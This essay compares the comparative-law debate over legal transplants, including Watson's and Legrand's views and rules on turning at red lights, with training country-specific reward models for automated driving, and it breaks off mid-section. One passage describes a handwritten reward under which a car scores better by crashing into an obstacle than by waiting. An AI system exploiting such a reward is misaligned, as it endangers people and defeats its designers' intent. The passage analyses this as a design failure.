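# Legal transplants and country-specific reward models: whether rules keep their meaning when moved between countries

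## What is being moved: legal rules and reward models

A legal transplant is a rule or legal institution that one jurisdiction takes from another. A jurisdiction is any territory with its own body of law, such as a country or a US state. The donor is the jurisdiction the rule comes from, and the recipient is the one that adopts it. Comparative lawyers have argued since the 1970s about whether a rule is still the same rule after such a move. Engineers now face a version of the same problem when they train AI systems with reward models, which score another model's behaviour. *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) proposes one reward model per country, so that a self-driving car learns local law and custom.

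### Turning at a red light

In most of the United States a driver may turn right at a red light. Under the terms in the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*, which are typical, the driver must stop at the line, yield to pedestrians, turn only when it is safe, and obey any NO TURN ON RED sign. Congress pushed the states towards this rule to save fuel. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, a state that wants federal money for its energy plan must have a traffic law allowing the turn "to the maximum extent practicable consistent with safety". Every state has allowed it as a general rule since 1980, according to the Mineta Transportation Institute's *Safer Intersections* (2025). In 1992 Congress extended the requirement to left turns at red from one one-way street onto another.

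Suppose Britain enacted the Californian sentence word for word. British drivers keep left, so a right turn crosses the oncoming lane, and under The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)* the driver has to wait for a safe gap in the oncoming traffic. Turning right at a red light would be worse, because the crossing road has a green light and the car would have to cut through one of its streams of traffic to join the other. An American who turns right on red joins the nearest stream without crossing any other, though the car may still cross the path of pedestrians. The British equivalent is a left turn. The American addition of 1992 fits this reading, since a left turn between one-way streets also crosses no other stream of cars.

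In that thought experiment Britain copied the *rule text*, the words of a rule as they stand in a statute, code or handbook, but lost the *function*, what the rule achieves on the road. A rule's *practice* is how people, police and courts in a place interpret it, apply it and tolerate breaches of it. Practice can differ greatly from the text even in the rule's home country. Researchers working for FHWA, the US Federal Highway Administration, studied drivers in several American cities between 1982 and 1984. Where turning right on red was legal, 56.9 percent of motorists did not come to a complete stop before doing so. Where a sign prohibited it, 3.7 percent of all right-turning drivers turned on red anyway, but the figure was 20 percent among those who had a chance to. The data are forty years old and don't show how often police enforced the rules, but they do show that many American drivers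 did not follow the words "after stopping".

Countries that drive on the left have different rules on turning left at a red light. Britain does not allow it. Drivers must not cross the white line on red, and the only exception for a turning car is a green arrow, according to *Light signals controlling traffic* in The Highway Code. In New South Wales, drivers may turn left on red after stopping, but only at lights with a sign permitting it, according to the NSW Government's *Traffic lights*. Local councils cannot put up that sign on their own authority, because any use of it requires written authorisation under Transport for NSW's *R2-20 Left Turn On Red Permitted After Stopping*. Singapore's traffic-signal rules, published by the government on Singapore Statutes Online, also require a sign for the turn. A translator who only swapped "right" for "left" in the Californian rule would therefore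 give the correct direction but the wrong default, because a driver in California may turn unless a sign forbids it, while a driver in Sydney or Singapore may turn only if a sign allows it.

A rule that serves the same function in two countries can also have different effects. In *Left-turn-on-red traffic scheme in Singapore*, Wong, Ho and Foo (2004) describe the scheme as equivalent to North America's right turn on red. It started at two junctions in 1997 and reached more than fifty within a year. They report substantial savings of time and energy and a small rise in accidents. The scheme was withdrawn from some junctions after conditions there worsened. Queensland also tried the left turn on red, and in 2021 its government moved to end it at 17 Brisbane junctions. In *'Left turn on red' scheme to be scrapped*, RACQ, the state's motoring club, attributed the decision to small time savings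 and a risk to pedestrians and cyclists.

The rule can also change within a country. The statute in the New York State Senate's *Traffic-control signal indications* allows right turns on red except in cities of a million or more people, which can opt in by local law. New York City mostly prohibits the turn, apart from some places on Staten Island, according to Automotive Dive's *Right turns on red puts pedestrians at risk, Mineta study says*. A driver from Buffalo who can turn right on red at home therefore has to wait for the green in Manhattan, under the same state statute.

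### Transplants outside traffic law

The phrase "legal transplants" comes from a 1974 book of that title by the legal historian Alan Watson. Graziadei (2006), in *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions*, regards the metaphor as imperfect because law often spreads gradually, whereas a transplant suggests a single operation. On this account, lawyers settled on it for want of a better one. Some writers prefer "circulation of legal models", "transfer" or "reception".

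Whole codes have moved in this way. Poland under Napoleon used the French civil code of 1804 untranslated, and the Dutch code of 1838 was essentially a translation of it. Countries that adopted the code often left out parts they did not want, such as the articles on marriage and divorce. Practice can diverge even where the wording stays the same, as Article 1384 shows. On what Graziadei calls an unlikely textual basis, France used the article to develop a comprehensive system of strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for damage caused by things in someone's custody. Italy and the Netherlands had also taken over the French code but developed no such system. Interpreters abroad often followed the code's wording more closely than the French did. A legislator who asked for "the French rule" would therefore have had to specify whether that meant the text or French lawyers' interpretation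 of it.

### How a reward model works

In machine learning, a *policy* is the trained system that chooses actions or answers. In reinforcement learning, someone must decide how to score what the policy does with a number called the reward. A training program then runs the policy, assigns the rewards, and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

One option is to write a formula by hand. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) covers the formulas researchers have written for self-driving cars. The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision and zero otherwise, so a scrape at walking pace gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Adding several terms together causes more problems. If the penalty is 1 for each second at a standstill and 50 for a crash (invented numbers), a car stuck behind a fixed obstacle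 does better by driving into it than by waiting a minute. Abouelazm and colleagues describe this failure, which they take from earlier work by Knox and colleagues.

A reward model puts a learned formula in place of the handwritten one. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Engineers collect outputs to judge. For a language model these are answers to a question. For a car they are trajectories, meaning paths through a given traffic scene.
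2. People judge them. In the scheme of Ullrich and colleagues, human experts give each trajectory a rating between zero and one for how desirable it is. The other common method is to show people two outputs and ask which is better.
3. Engineers train a model to predict these judgements, including for outputs that nobody has rated. This is the reward model.
4. They train the policy to produce outputs that get high scores from the reward model.

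In the last step, the policy receives the law only in the form of scores. If the raters overlooked a rule, or no scene in the collection involved it, the scores will reflect that rule only by luck.

Ratings can train a model directly, since there is a number to predict. Comparisons need a formula that connects scores to choices, and the usual one comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two outputs, the predicted probability that a person prefers $A$ is

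$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Suppose a car reaches a red light in Manhattan. In trajectory $A$ it waits for green, and in $B$ it stops and then turns right. If the reward model currently gives $A$ a score of 2.0 and $B$ a score of 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the predicted probability that a rater prefers waiting is $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or about 0.82. For each rater's choice, training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that choice, which is about 0.20 for waiting and 1.70 for turning. If 90 raters in 100 pick waiting, the gap that fits best is $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2.

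The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A 2.0 from one country's reward model and a 2.0 from another's therefore have no common meaning. Ratings from zero to one have fixed ends, but experts in Munich and Manila may still mean different things by 0.7.

The formula also shows what happens when engineers pool raters from places with different rules. Suppose 90 percent of raters in Manhattan prefer waiting and 90 percent in Buffalo prefer turning, and the training data contain equal numbers of raters from each city but don't record the city. The pooled share that prefers waiting is 50 percent, so the best-fitting gap is zero. The resulting reward model gives the two trajectories equal scores in both cities, which matches neither city's rule.

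Engineers can also train a model without a reward model. In *distillation*, they train one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher may be the same model with extra information. For example, engineers can give a language model the New York statute together with a question, record its answer, and then train it to give that answer without the statute. If the teacher's answer gets the statute wrong, the student learns the same mistake. A *training target* is whatever engineers train a model to match or maximise, such as a reward, a set of ratings or a teacher's answers.

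### When the right answer changes

Buffalo and Manhattan also illustrate a standard term from machine learning. Write $X$ for the situation and $Y$ for the correct response to it. $P(X)$ describes how often each situation comes up, and $P(Y|X)$ describes which response is correct given the situation. Ullrich and colleagues define *concept shift* as a difference between development and operation of this form:

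$$P_{dev}(Y|X)\neq P_{ops}(Y|X),\qquad P_{dev}(X)=P_{ops}(X)$$

When only the rule changes, the situations stay the same but the right answers differ. For example, one set of video clips of cars at red lights could be labeled twice, once by the rule for Buffalo and once by the rule for Manhattan. In *covariate shift*, the situations change but the right answers don't, as when a car that learned to drive in dry weather has to drive in snow. Real moves tend to involve both kinds of change. A Californian car in London faces a different rule and traffic on the other side of the road.

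Ullrich and colleagues observe that detecting a shift matters more in practice than identifying its type, because engineers seldom know the process that generated their data. That is reasonable advice for perception, but it seems too hasty for legal rules. More footage from Buffalo, if it is varied enough, will help a model handle snow, but it won't help with the red light in Manhattan and may make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

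Whether there is concept shift depends on what one counts as part of the situation. If $X$ includes the name of the city, the correct response given $X$ is the same everywhere, so formally there is no concept shift. The system must still have learned what the name of the city implies.

### From law to target, and from country to country

A rule can change at two points before it reaches a car in another country. The first is when law becomes a training target within one country, as when New York's statute turns into ratings of trajectories at New York junctions. The second is when a rule, a training target or a finished policy moves from one country to another. The lawyers' debate concerns the second point, but turning law into a training target has no close counterpart in the history of transplants, since Italy, for example, could adopt the French code without first turning it into numbers.

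Turning a rule into a target requires choices even when the rule doesn't cross a border. In a rolling turn, a car slows to walking pace at a red light but never fully stops. An expert in Buffalo who rates this turn by the text of New York's rule would score it near zero. Another who rates by normal driving might give it 0.8, since more than half of the drivers in the FHWA study turned without a full stop. Both could claim in good faith to be applying New York's rule, but their ratings would train cars to drive differently.

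Moving a trained policy between countries also differs from moving a statute. When a legislature borrows a statute, the recipient country's own judges, police and citizens develop the practice of applying it, as happened with the French code in Italy and the Netherlands. A trained policy already incorporates the practice of whoever rated the donor country's trajectories.

When a car does the wrong thing at a red light away from home, the engineers may have failed to put the rule into the training target correctly, or they may have taken the rule somewhere it doesn't apply. Testing the car at home helps to tell which. If a policy trained for Buffalo rolls through red lights in Buffalo too, the change of place didn't cause the fault. If it stops and turns correctly in Buffalo and then does the same in Manhattan, the engineers captured New York State's general rule well enough but applied it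 where a different rule holds.

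## Watson's view: rules move easily between societies

Alan Watson saw the spread of the French civil code as an ordinary event. He thought that law changes mostly when lawyers copy other people's law, and that this can work even between dissimilar societies. He was arguing against the old and popular idea that a people's law grows out of its own character. Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that one nation's laws would suit another only by great coincidence, and the German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny later traced law to the *Volk*, the people. Hoeflich (1987) describes a problem with this idea in *Law, Society, and Reception*. If law came only from a society's own needs, foreign law would rarely be useful, yet most legal systems constantly borrow it.

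Watson (1993), in *Legal Transplants*, the second edition of the 1974 book, argued that societies take most of their laws from elsewhere, so most law operates in a society very different from the one that created it. Mousourakis (2013), in *Legal Transplants and Legal Development*, quotes him as writing that "most changes in most systems are the result of borrowing." One of Watson's examples is a set of rules on the property of married couples. The Visigoths, a Germanic people of the early Middle Ages, brought these rules to the Iberian Peninsula, and they later spread from Spain to California and then to other western states. Watson (1978), in *Comparative Law and Legal Change*, wrote that the two most startling traits of legal rules are how easily they move and how long they can last.

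### What Watson means by a rule

In Watson's account, anything that one lawyer can write down and another can find can move between societies. This includes single rules, institutions, concepts and even the order of topics in a law book. One chapter of *Legal Transplants* traces the arrangement of Justinian's Institutes, a sixth-century Roman textbook, through several centuries of Scottish legal writing and into law-school courses. Watson therefore uses "rule" to mean roughly what the rule's text expresses, so a good translation still counts as the same rule. His definition mostly excludes how the rule is applied in practice.

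When Watson called transplants "socially easy", he meant that a legislature can adopt a foreign rule even if its society differs from the one the rule came from. This claim is weaker than it first sounds, because he did not say that borrowers leave a rule unaltered or that it works the same way in the new country. According to Mousourakis, he accepted that even an unaltered rule may have an entirely different impact in its new setting. He also warned that, unless two systems are closely related, their legal values may differ so much that discovering a shared rule means almost nothing.

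Watson did not think that borrowing was always wise. In a later essay, also called *Legal Transplants*, he wrote that it may serve neither society at large nor its ruling elite, but that it is efficient for lawmakers because it saves them from thinking. He also did some of this work himself, revising a draft civil code for Armenia with a colleague at the request of the US government's aid agency, as Reitz records in *Remembering Alan Watson*.

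### Roman rules in Germanic kingdoms

Hoeflich tests Watson's account against the early Middle Ages. In 438 the emperor Theodosius II published a code of Roman law, which soon governed the western provinces. By the early sixth century Germanic kings controlled Gaul, roughly modern France. They held that the law that applied to people depended on which people they belonged to, not on where they lived, so they could have kept Roman law for their Roman subjects and Germanic custom for their own people. The Visigothic king Alaric II did issue a Roman code for the Romans. But the separate code for the Visigoths also contained Roman rules, and so did the larger code that replaced it.

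Some of this borrowing met an obvious need. The Ostrogoths in Italy had inherited roads, monuments and large buildings but had no law about them, so they used the Roman rules. The Visigoths in Spain took over clear Roman rules on the treatment of captives. The Visigothic code also included Roman commercial law, which is harder to explain by need. Hoeflich doubts that early medieval society had any demand for rules that sophisticated. The codes took much less from the Roman law of marriage, where Germanic customs were radically different, and they changed the marriage rules they did take.

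The later history is the strongest support for Watson's view. After the Visigothic kingdom in Spain fell, jurists elsewhere went on citing its laws, including in the territories that became France and Germany. By then the rules had a reputation as good Roman law, and a jurist who found no local custom on some point could cite them and look learned. Hoeflich takes from Watson the idea that social demand may start the process, but once a rule exists, the legal profession preserves and develops it with little further input from society.

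Hoeflich qualifies the first stage by pointing out that the people who judged what society needed were a small group of royal counsellors, many of Gallo-Roman descent. Historians know little about what anyone else wanted, so this case shows that nobody stopped the counsellors but can't show that society was indifferent to the borrowed rules.

### Who pays for the dead horse

A second case shows more precisely what survives when a rule moves between countries. On Monday, a buyer agrees to pay 1,000 for a horse to be delivered on Wednesday. On Tuesday, lightning kills the horse. Does the buyer still have to pay? Watson discussed this question in a short chapter, and Gerkens (2024), in *50 Years of Alan Watson's Legal Transplants*, extends the discussion to more countries. Roman law influenced all the modern systems in the table. "Delivery" includes the German act of transfer that serves the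 same function.

| Legal system | Buyer becomes owner on | Buyer bears the risk from | Must the buyer pay for the horse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman law under Justinian | delivery | agreement | yes |
| France | agreement | agreement | yes |
| Germany | delivery | delivery | no |
| Switzerland | delivery | agreement | yes |
| Quebec | agreement | delivery | no |

The Swiss answer matches the Roman one, but apparently by accident. According to Gerkens, the German-speaking jurists wanted the German rule and the French-speaking jurists wanted the French one, so the code adopted the German rule on ownership and the French rule on risk. It is hard to see the spirit of the Swiss people in this, except perhaps a willingness to compromise. Watson advised anyone looking for a people's spirit in its law to look at the details where it departs from other systems.

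The concepts in the table all moved easily between countries. Lawyers in five systems separate ownership from risk and choose between the same two moments, agreement and delivery. Their answers still differ, and the difference matters to the buyer. The case supports Watson's view of where legal ideas come from, but it also shows that shared origins are poor evidence that two countries will decide a dispute the same way.

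The Roman rule was also more complicated than the version later lawyers inherited. Gerkens favours a reconstruction in which the earlier Roman jurists left the risk with the seller and the opposite view won only after a long controversy. Even then, a Roman seller had to guard the goods until delivery and was liable if a thief took them. A legislator who copied only the words "the buyer bears the risk" would have adopted a rule harsher on buyers than the Roman one.

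### How lawyers choose a donor

If resemblance between societies doesn't decide what lawyers borrow, something else must. Mousourakis lists four factors that Watson identified.

- Accessibility: the rule is in writing, and lawyers can easily find and understand it.
- Habit: lawyers who have borrowed from a system before tend to return to it, even for rules that are not appropriate.
- Chance: a particular book happens to be in a particular library, or some lawyers happened to study abroad.
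- Prestige: lawyers regard the donor's law as superior.

Prestige matters because judges and scholars, rather than rulers, made much of the law. Watson observed in *From Legal Transplants to Legal Formants* that Western rulers took little interest in lawmaking most of the time. This left private law, the law of contracts, property, family and injuries between private persons, largely to judges and scholars, who had no power to legislate. A judge could hardly justify a decision by saying he liked the result, so he needed an authority to cite. If his own system offered none, he could cite a respected foreign one. Mousourakis uses the term "transplant bias" for the resulting habit of accepting a rule because it is Roman and Roman law is considered superior, without comparing the rule with the alternatives.

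The revival of Roman law in medieval Europe fits this description. Around 1070, scholars in Bologna began to study Justinian's texts, which no political power then enforced. As Graziadei recounts, universities then trained generations of judges, administrators and advocates in Roman law, and these graduates took it into practice. Roman law had far less influence in England, which already had central courts whose lawyers mostly learned by practising. Accessibility seems to have mattered more in Latin America. When most of its countries became independent, the only civil codes available in practice were the French one and Austria's of 1811.

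Belgium shows how long habit can last. The French code applied there from 1804 because Belgium was then part of France. The Belgian constitution of 1831 called for the French codes to be replaced as soon as possible. According to Gerkens, serious work on the present replacement for the civil code began in 2014, and by 2024 half of its ten books were in force. One of these books defines a legal obligation in words that are almost a translation of Justinian's Institutes. Gerkens asked the drafter and learned that he did not know the Roman source and thought this was just the traditional definition. However, he had studied at a faculty whose Roman law course used that passage.

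A borrower may also misunderstand a rule and still benefit from it. In *Legal Transplants*, Watson includes mistake, along with chance and authority, in his account of how Roman law reached Scotland. Mousourakis reports Watson's view that a recipient need not know the context in which the donor developed a rule. A court that uses a foreign rule to settle a local dispute needs a workable answer, and a misreading of the original may provide one. The medieval scholars of Roman law also read their sources with contemporary problems in mind and reinterpreted them when they saw reason to. A rule can even influence a legal system that rejects it. Watson's later essay gives the example of the French law on civil wrongs (the part of the code that contains Article 1384), which owes much to Roman law that the French did not accept.

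### Private law and the books of lawyers

The main weakness of Watson's case is that his evidence is narrow. He mostly studied Western private law, through codes, treatises and other texts by lawyers. A historian who reads only such texts will naturally find that lawyers matter a great deal. Hoeflich, who admires Watson, thinks that society as a whole is indifferent to most rules of private law, which leaves lawyers free to shape them. He expects general social attitudes to have more influence on family law, and lawyers to have the most freedom in court procedure.

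One of Watson's answers was that, historically, no area of private law has strongly resisted foreign influence, not even those that sociologists regard as rooted in culture. Turkey's adoption of Swiss civil law in 1926 is a good test, since it replaced Islamic law, including on the family. The new code remained law, but Graziadei reports that most of the population resisted the change and that official and unofficial law still exist side by side. The rules moved by Watson's definition, but knowing that would have been little help in predicting how a Turkish family would behave in 1930.

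Watson also answered his critics with an account of what law is. Watson (1983), in *Legal Change*, reconsidered his main conclusions, and Mousourakis quotes the central passage. Watson argued that law is part of culture, but that the culture that matters most is that of the lawmakers, the small group with "their hands on the levers of legal change". Economic and political pressures shape a rule only as far as lawmakers are aware of them, and lawmakers respond with the legal materials they know. If that is right, lawyers' texts are the proper evidence for how law changes. They are still poor evidence for what people outside the profession do, but Watson's argument didn't depend on that. He answered Pierre Legrand in the same way. Legrand held that a rule with a new meaning is a new rule, and Watson replied that he had never expected the meaning to stay identical, only that shared rules would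 make two systems more alike.

Watson believed that his factors operated outside the West too. He could have cited Japan, whose imperial court adopted the codes of China's T'ang dynasty in the eighth century.

Traffic law is a difficult case for Watson because it is public law and governments take an active interest in it, as Congress did with the right turn on red. Drivers and pedestrians also deal with it every day, whereas few people ever think about exactly when a horse changes owners. Watson's history therefore supports conclusions about driving rules only by analogy.

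### Two predictions for training targets

Watson's theory is about legislators, judges and scholars. Applying it to reward models assumes that engineers and training data can play a similar part, which his historical work does not test. If that assumption holds, his view suggests two predictions.

The first is that *technical rules should keep usable content across borders*. "Technical" has to be defined in advance, because otherwise any rule that moved successfully could be called technical. Here, a rule is technical if someone could state when it applies and what it requires without describing local custom. "Stop before the line when the light is red" meets this definition, but "Give way to a pedestrian who seems about to cross" does not, because drivers in different cities judge differently whether a pedestrian is about to cross.

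The horse example suggests what "usable content" would look like, since the five legal systems shared the concepts and differed in the settings. The rules for turning on red in California and New South Wales also differ in two settings, the direction of the turn and whether it is allowed where there is no sign. If Watson's view applies to training targets too, engineers who move one from California to Sydney should be able to keep most of its treatment of the turn and change those two settings.

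Engineers could test this by adapting a Californian reward model to Sydney and counting the local ratings it needs to predict Sydney experts' judgements as well as a model built there from scratch. The adapted model should need far fewer ratings than the model built from scratch for technical rules, and its advantage should shrink for rules that depend on custom. The prediction would be wrong if the adapted model saved no more ratings on the technical rules than on the others. Accident figures would not test the prediction, because Watson never claimed that a borrowed rule has the same effects everywhere.

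The prediction should also hold better for a handwritten penalty, such as one for crossing the line on red, than for a set of ratings. The penalty is close to a rule in Watson's sense, while the ratings also carry the raters' own practice. Watson's borrowers could misunderstand a rule without much harm because local courts kept developing it after it arrived, but a car that misapplies a rule will go on doing so until somebody notices and retrains it.

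The second prediction is that *systems should borrow most from the best-documented and most prestigious donor, whether or not its law fits*. A language model learns from text, and some countries' law fills far more pages than others', so the amount of text could have the effect that prestige has on human lawmakers. Engineers who start a new country's reward model from the one they already have resemble lawmakers who borrow out of habit. Raters and engineers may also treat the law they know best as the normal case. The closest human parallel is the Belgian drafter, who reproduced a Roman definition from his education and took it for common knowledge. A model could likewise answer a question about Singapore with a Californian rule without mentioning California.

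This prediction is more specific than a general complaint about missing data because it concerns the direction of the errors. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a chatbot names the default speed limit in towns for ten countries and gets four wrong. If it were guessing, the four wrong answers would probably scatter. On Watson's account, most of them should match the limit in one well-documented country. A question about turning on red would make a worse test, because it has only a few possible answers and a match could easily be a coincidence. The test should also leave out countries that copied their limit from the well-documented country, since that limit is the correct answer there. Researchers have begun to audit which country's law chatbots assume when the user doesn't name one.

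Such tests would have trouble separating prestige from accessibility, because lawyers write more about the law they admire. The difference matters to an engineer because adding documents from the neglected country should reduce a bias caused by the volume of text, but may do little if the cause is the raters' respect for a foreign legal system, since the same raters will still decide which answers look right.

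## Legrand's view: the words move and the meaning does not

Pierre Legrand, who teaches comparative law at the Sorbonne, thinks Watson mistook the movement of words for the movement of rules. In *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* (1997), he argues that a rule includes the meaning people give to its words, and that this meaning does not carry over when another country adopts the words. If he is right, the countries that adopted Roman law on who pays for a dead horse never had the Roman rule.

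Legrand bases his account of Watson on a passage about contract law, which he quotes at length as evidence that Watson reduces law to rules, and rules to bare statements. In it, Watson responds to a former member of the Scottish Law Commission, a law reform body, who had described an attempt to unify the contract law of England and Scotland. The two teams had found that they brought opposed habits of thought to their supposed common ground. Watson called this too academic, since the rules were already similar and practising lawyers and businessmen noticed only differences in the rules.

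### The argument step by step

Legrand's reasoning has five steps.

1. A rule needs a meaning. Nobody could follow or break a string of words that meant nothing.
2. The words supply only part of the meaning. The rest, perhaps most of it, comes from the people who apply the rule to actual events.
3. Those people rely on assumptions that they have absorbed from their surroundings, mostly without noticing. Law school instils many of them, but Legrand thinks the process starts in childhood.
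4. These assumptions differ between countries, so people in another country give the same words a different meaning.
5. The words and their meaning together make up the rule, so a different meaning makes a different rule.

Write $w$ for the words, $x$ for their meaning in the donor country and $y$ for their meaning in the recipient. The conclusion is then

$$x\neq y \;\Rightarrow\; (w,x)\neq(w,y)$$

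Legrand says nearly the same thing himself, assuming for the sake of argument that both countries use the same language. Translation makes the problem worse, and he cites the critic Walter Benjamin, who wrote that *Brot* does not mean to a German what *pain* means to a French person, though both words translate as "bread".

The third step concerns shared interpretation rather than private opinion. Lawyers belong to what Legrand calls an interpretive community, a group whose members shape and limit one another's readings of a rule. When readings compete, Legrand thinks that one wins because its supporters have more power, as judges may have over professors, and that the losing readings would also have made sense of the rule.

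Suppose a country adopted California's requirement that a driver turning on red yield to pedestrians. Anyone who knows English can tell that this forbids driving into a person on the crossing. What drivers, police and judges in that country are used to determines whether it also protects someone standing at the kerb looking at a phone. On Legrand's view, both parts of the meaning belong to the rule, so the country has created a new rule with the same words as California's.

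### A French distinction in an English court

Legrand's main example is *O'Reilly v Mackman*, a 1982 decision by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. The judges held that a person with a public-law complaint had to apply for judicial review, a separate procedure, instead of bringing an ordinary lawsuit. Drawing on the legal scholar J. W. F. Allison, Legrand traces the distinction between public and private law to nineteenth-century France. France had a distinct state administration, judges who led the investigation of a case, and a need for judges who were both independent and expert in administration. England had no such background, and the decision set off a wide debate about which cases counted as public law and what judges should do with them.

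The example shows that English lawyers struggled with an imported distinction, but not why. Their habits of thought may not have suited it, or England may have lacked the French institutions. Legrand's argument depends on the first explanation. The difference also matters to an engineer, because it is much easier to find out which courts a country has than how its lawyers think. The case also doesn't test whether identical words keep their meaning, because the English judges did not copy a French text.

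Elsewhere Legrand offers less evidence. Watson had written that both France before its civil code and the Prussian code of 1794 accepted the Roman rules on ownership and risk in a sale. Legrand answers that the Romans wrote theirs in Latin for sixth-century Constantinople, while the French and the Prussians wrote in their own languages for very different societies. He infers that lawyers in the three places must have understood the rules differently, and admits that he is saying this before any empirical demonstration. To support the claim, he would need a dispute that two countries decided differently under the same words.

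### Watson's reply

In *Legal History and a Common Law for Europe*, Watson (2001) complained that Legrand had caricatured him too grossly for it to be an accident. He objected, among other things, to how Legrand had shortened one of his sentences. Watson had written of continual massive borrowing and of the "longevity of rules and institutions", but Legrand's version mentions only the borrowing of rules. The omission matters because Legrand criticised Watson for treating law as nothing but rules, mostly statutes, when Watson had always included institutions, concepts and structures.

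Watson also thought that he and Legrand were largely discussing different things. He used "transplant" to mean only that one society copies another's law, whereas Legrand used it for a rule that arrives with its meaning intact. Watson found it hard to imagine that anyone believed in transplants of that kind. Foljanty (2015), in *Legal Transfers as Processes of Cultural Translation*, partly supports this reading. She calls both positions "quite extreme" and notes that Legrand never doubted that legislators use foreign law as a model.

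Watson compared a transplanted rule to a seedling that he sells to someone who plants it in different soil and feeds it a different fertilizer. It may flourish or wither. As Watson understands him, Legrand would have to say that it is no longer the same plant. But a seedling leaves the first garden, while a donor country keeps its rule and the borrowing country gains a second one. Two plants grown from one packet of seed would be a closer comparison. A gardener would call them the same variety rather than the same plant, and Watson's history probably requires no more than that.

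Watson's reply about bread is better. Bread means one thing to a poor housewife in a French village and another to a rich Parisian, so the difference Benjamin saw between countries also exists within one. Watson says the same of a ban on cocaine, which means different things to a petty dealer, a recreational user and a police officer. This example works less well against Legrand, because "meaning" has two senses here. The dealer and the officer disagree about what the ban means for their lives, but they can agree completely on which acts it forbids. Legrand's argument depends on disagreement about which acts a rule forbids, and his own example of *Brot* and *pain* doesn't show that either.

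The one real disagreement left between Watson and Legrand is whether sharing a statute can make lawyers in two countries think more alike. Watson thought it could, while Legrand expects the recipient's culture to absorb the words and change little. They therefore also disagreed about a common civil code for the European Union. Legrand opposed it, while Watson thought it would be reasonably easy to draft and would bring the countries' private law closer together, though never into full agreement.

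### How much of the meaning has to change

Legrand's premises support his claim that a rule changes when it moves between countries, but not his further claim that what crosses the border is at best "a meaningless form of words". The first claim requires only one difference between $x$ and $y$. The second requires that they have nothing in common, but in his second step Legrand accepts that part of a rule's meaning comes from the words before anyone interprets them. He calls this part acontextual, and $x$ and $y$ can share it.

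Even the modest claim implies more than it should, because no two French judges have exactly the same assumptions. By a strict standard, France would then have as many versions of each rule as it has judges. Legrand addresses this problem in his chapter for *Law, Culture and Identity in Central and Eastern Europe* (2024), edited by Cercel, Mercescu and Sadowski. He writes that a legal culture "is not monolithic" and that it would be obtuse to think all French jurists alike. On his account, culture exists only in individual minds and holds together because people repeat one another's behaviour in ways that are "identical enough".

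That description is sensible, but it turns a question of principle into a question of degree. If two French judges share a rule because their readings are close enough, a French judge and a Belgian judge might share one too, and only a comparison of their decisions could settle whether they do. Legrand does not seem willing to treat the question as one of degree. The glossary in *The Ways of Negative Comparative Law* (2026) still defines a legal transplant as "impossible" and adds that the metaphor belongs to botany and medicine. It defines "same as" as "different from", and it restates Leibniz's principle that where there is more than one thing there is no identity, and where there is no identity there is difference. By that standard, no two people share a rule, and national borders have no special importance.

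Legrand's defenders could answer more convincingly that institutions make borders matter. French judges have similar training, and higher courts can overrule those who stray from the usual reading. No court has this power over both Californian and Australian judges. This is a good reason to expect larger differences between countries than within them, though one would have to measure how much larger.

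Some recent French reforms show what Legrand means by absorption. In the 2024 chapter he lists plea bargaining (2004), constitutional review at a litigant's request (2010) and class actions (2014), and says that French law became no less French. The French have distrusted judges since before the Revolution, so they set up constitutional review as a non-judicial process. In 2021 a former schoolteacher with no legal background joined the body that carries it out. This fits his theory, but a French litigant can now get a statute reviewed, so the reform brought in more than new words.

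### Four words in common law and Chinese courts

In *Same Words, Different Worlds*, Lim and Akdemir (2026), two legal scholars in Singapore, apply this thinking to AI. They use judicial guidelines, case law and policy documents to compare courts in the United States, Britain and Australia with courts in China. International documents on AI use words such as "transparency" and "fairness" as if everyone agreed on what they mean. Lim and Akdemir, who cite Legrand on legal culture, find that the courts understand these words differently.

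| Word | Common law courts | Chinese courts |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | accuracy in the individual case, which the opposing parties can contest | reliability of the whole system under central oversight |
| Bias | a threat to individual rights | a threat to social harmony, and a technical flaw |
| Transparency | lets the parties challenge a decision | lets supervising authorities see how courts work |
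| Procedural fairness | due process, which AI may threaten | good governance, which AI can support |

Because of these differences, a court system could disclose nothing to the parties, report everything to its supervisors and sincerely call itself transparent. A defendant who relied on an international promise of transparency might then be unable to challenge the software used in the case.

The study is good evidence that a shared word can hide a disagreement, but weaker evidence that it must. Common law and Chinese courts work under different political regimes as well as different legal traditions. Lim and Akdemir respond to this objection by arguing that the illusion of agreement is clearest and most consequential in this pair. They consider France and Germany less useful because those countries generally share the common law world's commitment to democracy and individual rights. Their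 reasoning is sound for their purpose, but it implies that a word's meaning differs much less between some countries than between others. "Fairness" is also far more abstract than any word in the rule on stopping at a red light, so interpreters have more room to differ.

Two other features of the paper fit badly with Legrand's strong claim. Its opening example comes from a single country, where Republicans in Congress talked about abortion in terms of babies and Democrats in terms of women's choice. Lim and Akdemir also recommend that negotiators learn to translate between the two sets of meanings, which would be pointless if an outsider could never grasp them.

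### A prediction about identical text

Legrand's argument concerns lawyers and judges. Extended by inference to people who rate a car's behaviour, it suggests that *experts from different countries will judge the same scenes differently under the same rule text, and that more text will not close the gap.*

London and Sydney would be convenient cities for a test, since people in both speak English and drive on the left. Experts in each city could watch the same hundred video clips and rate from zero to one how well each driver obeyed a single sentence, such as "Give way to a pedestrian who seems about to cross." Researchers would need to ask about that sentence rather than good driving in general, because otherwise the experts would probably apply their own country's traffic law. Inventing a rule that neither country has would reduce that risk further.

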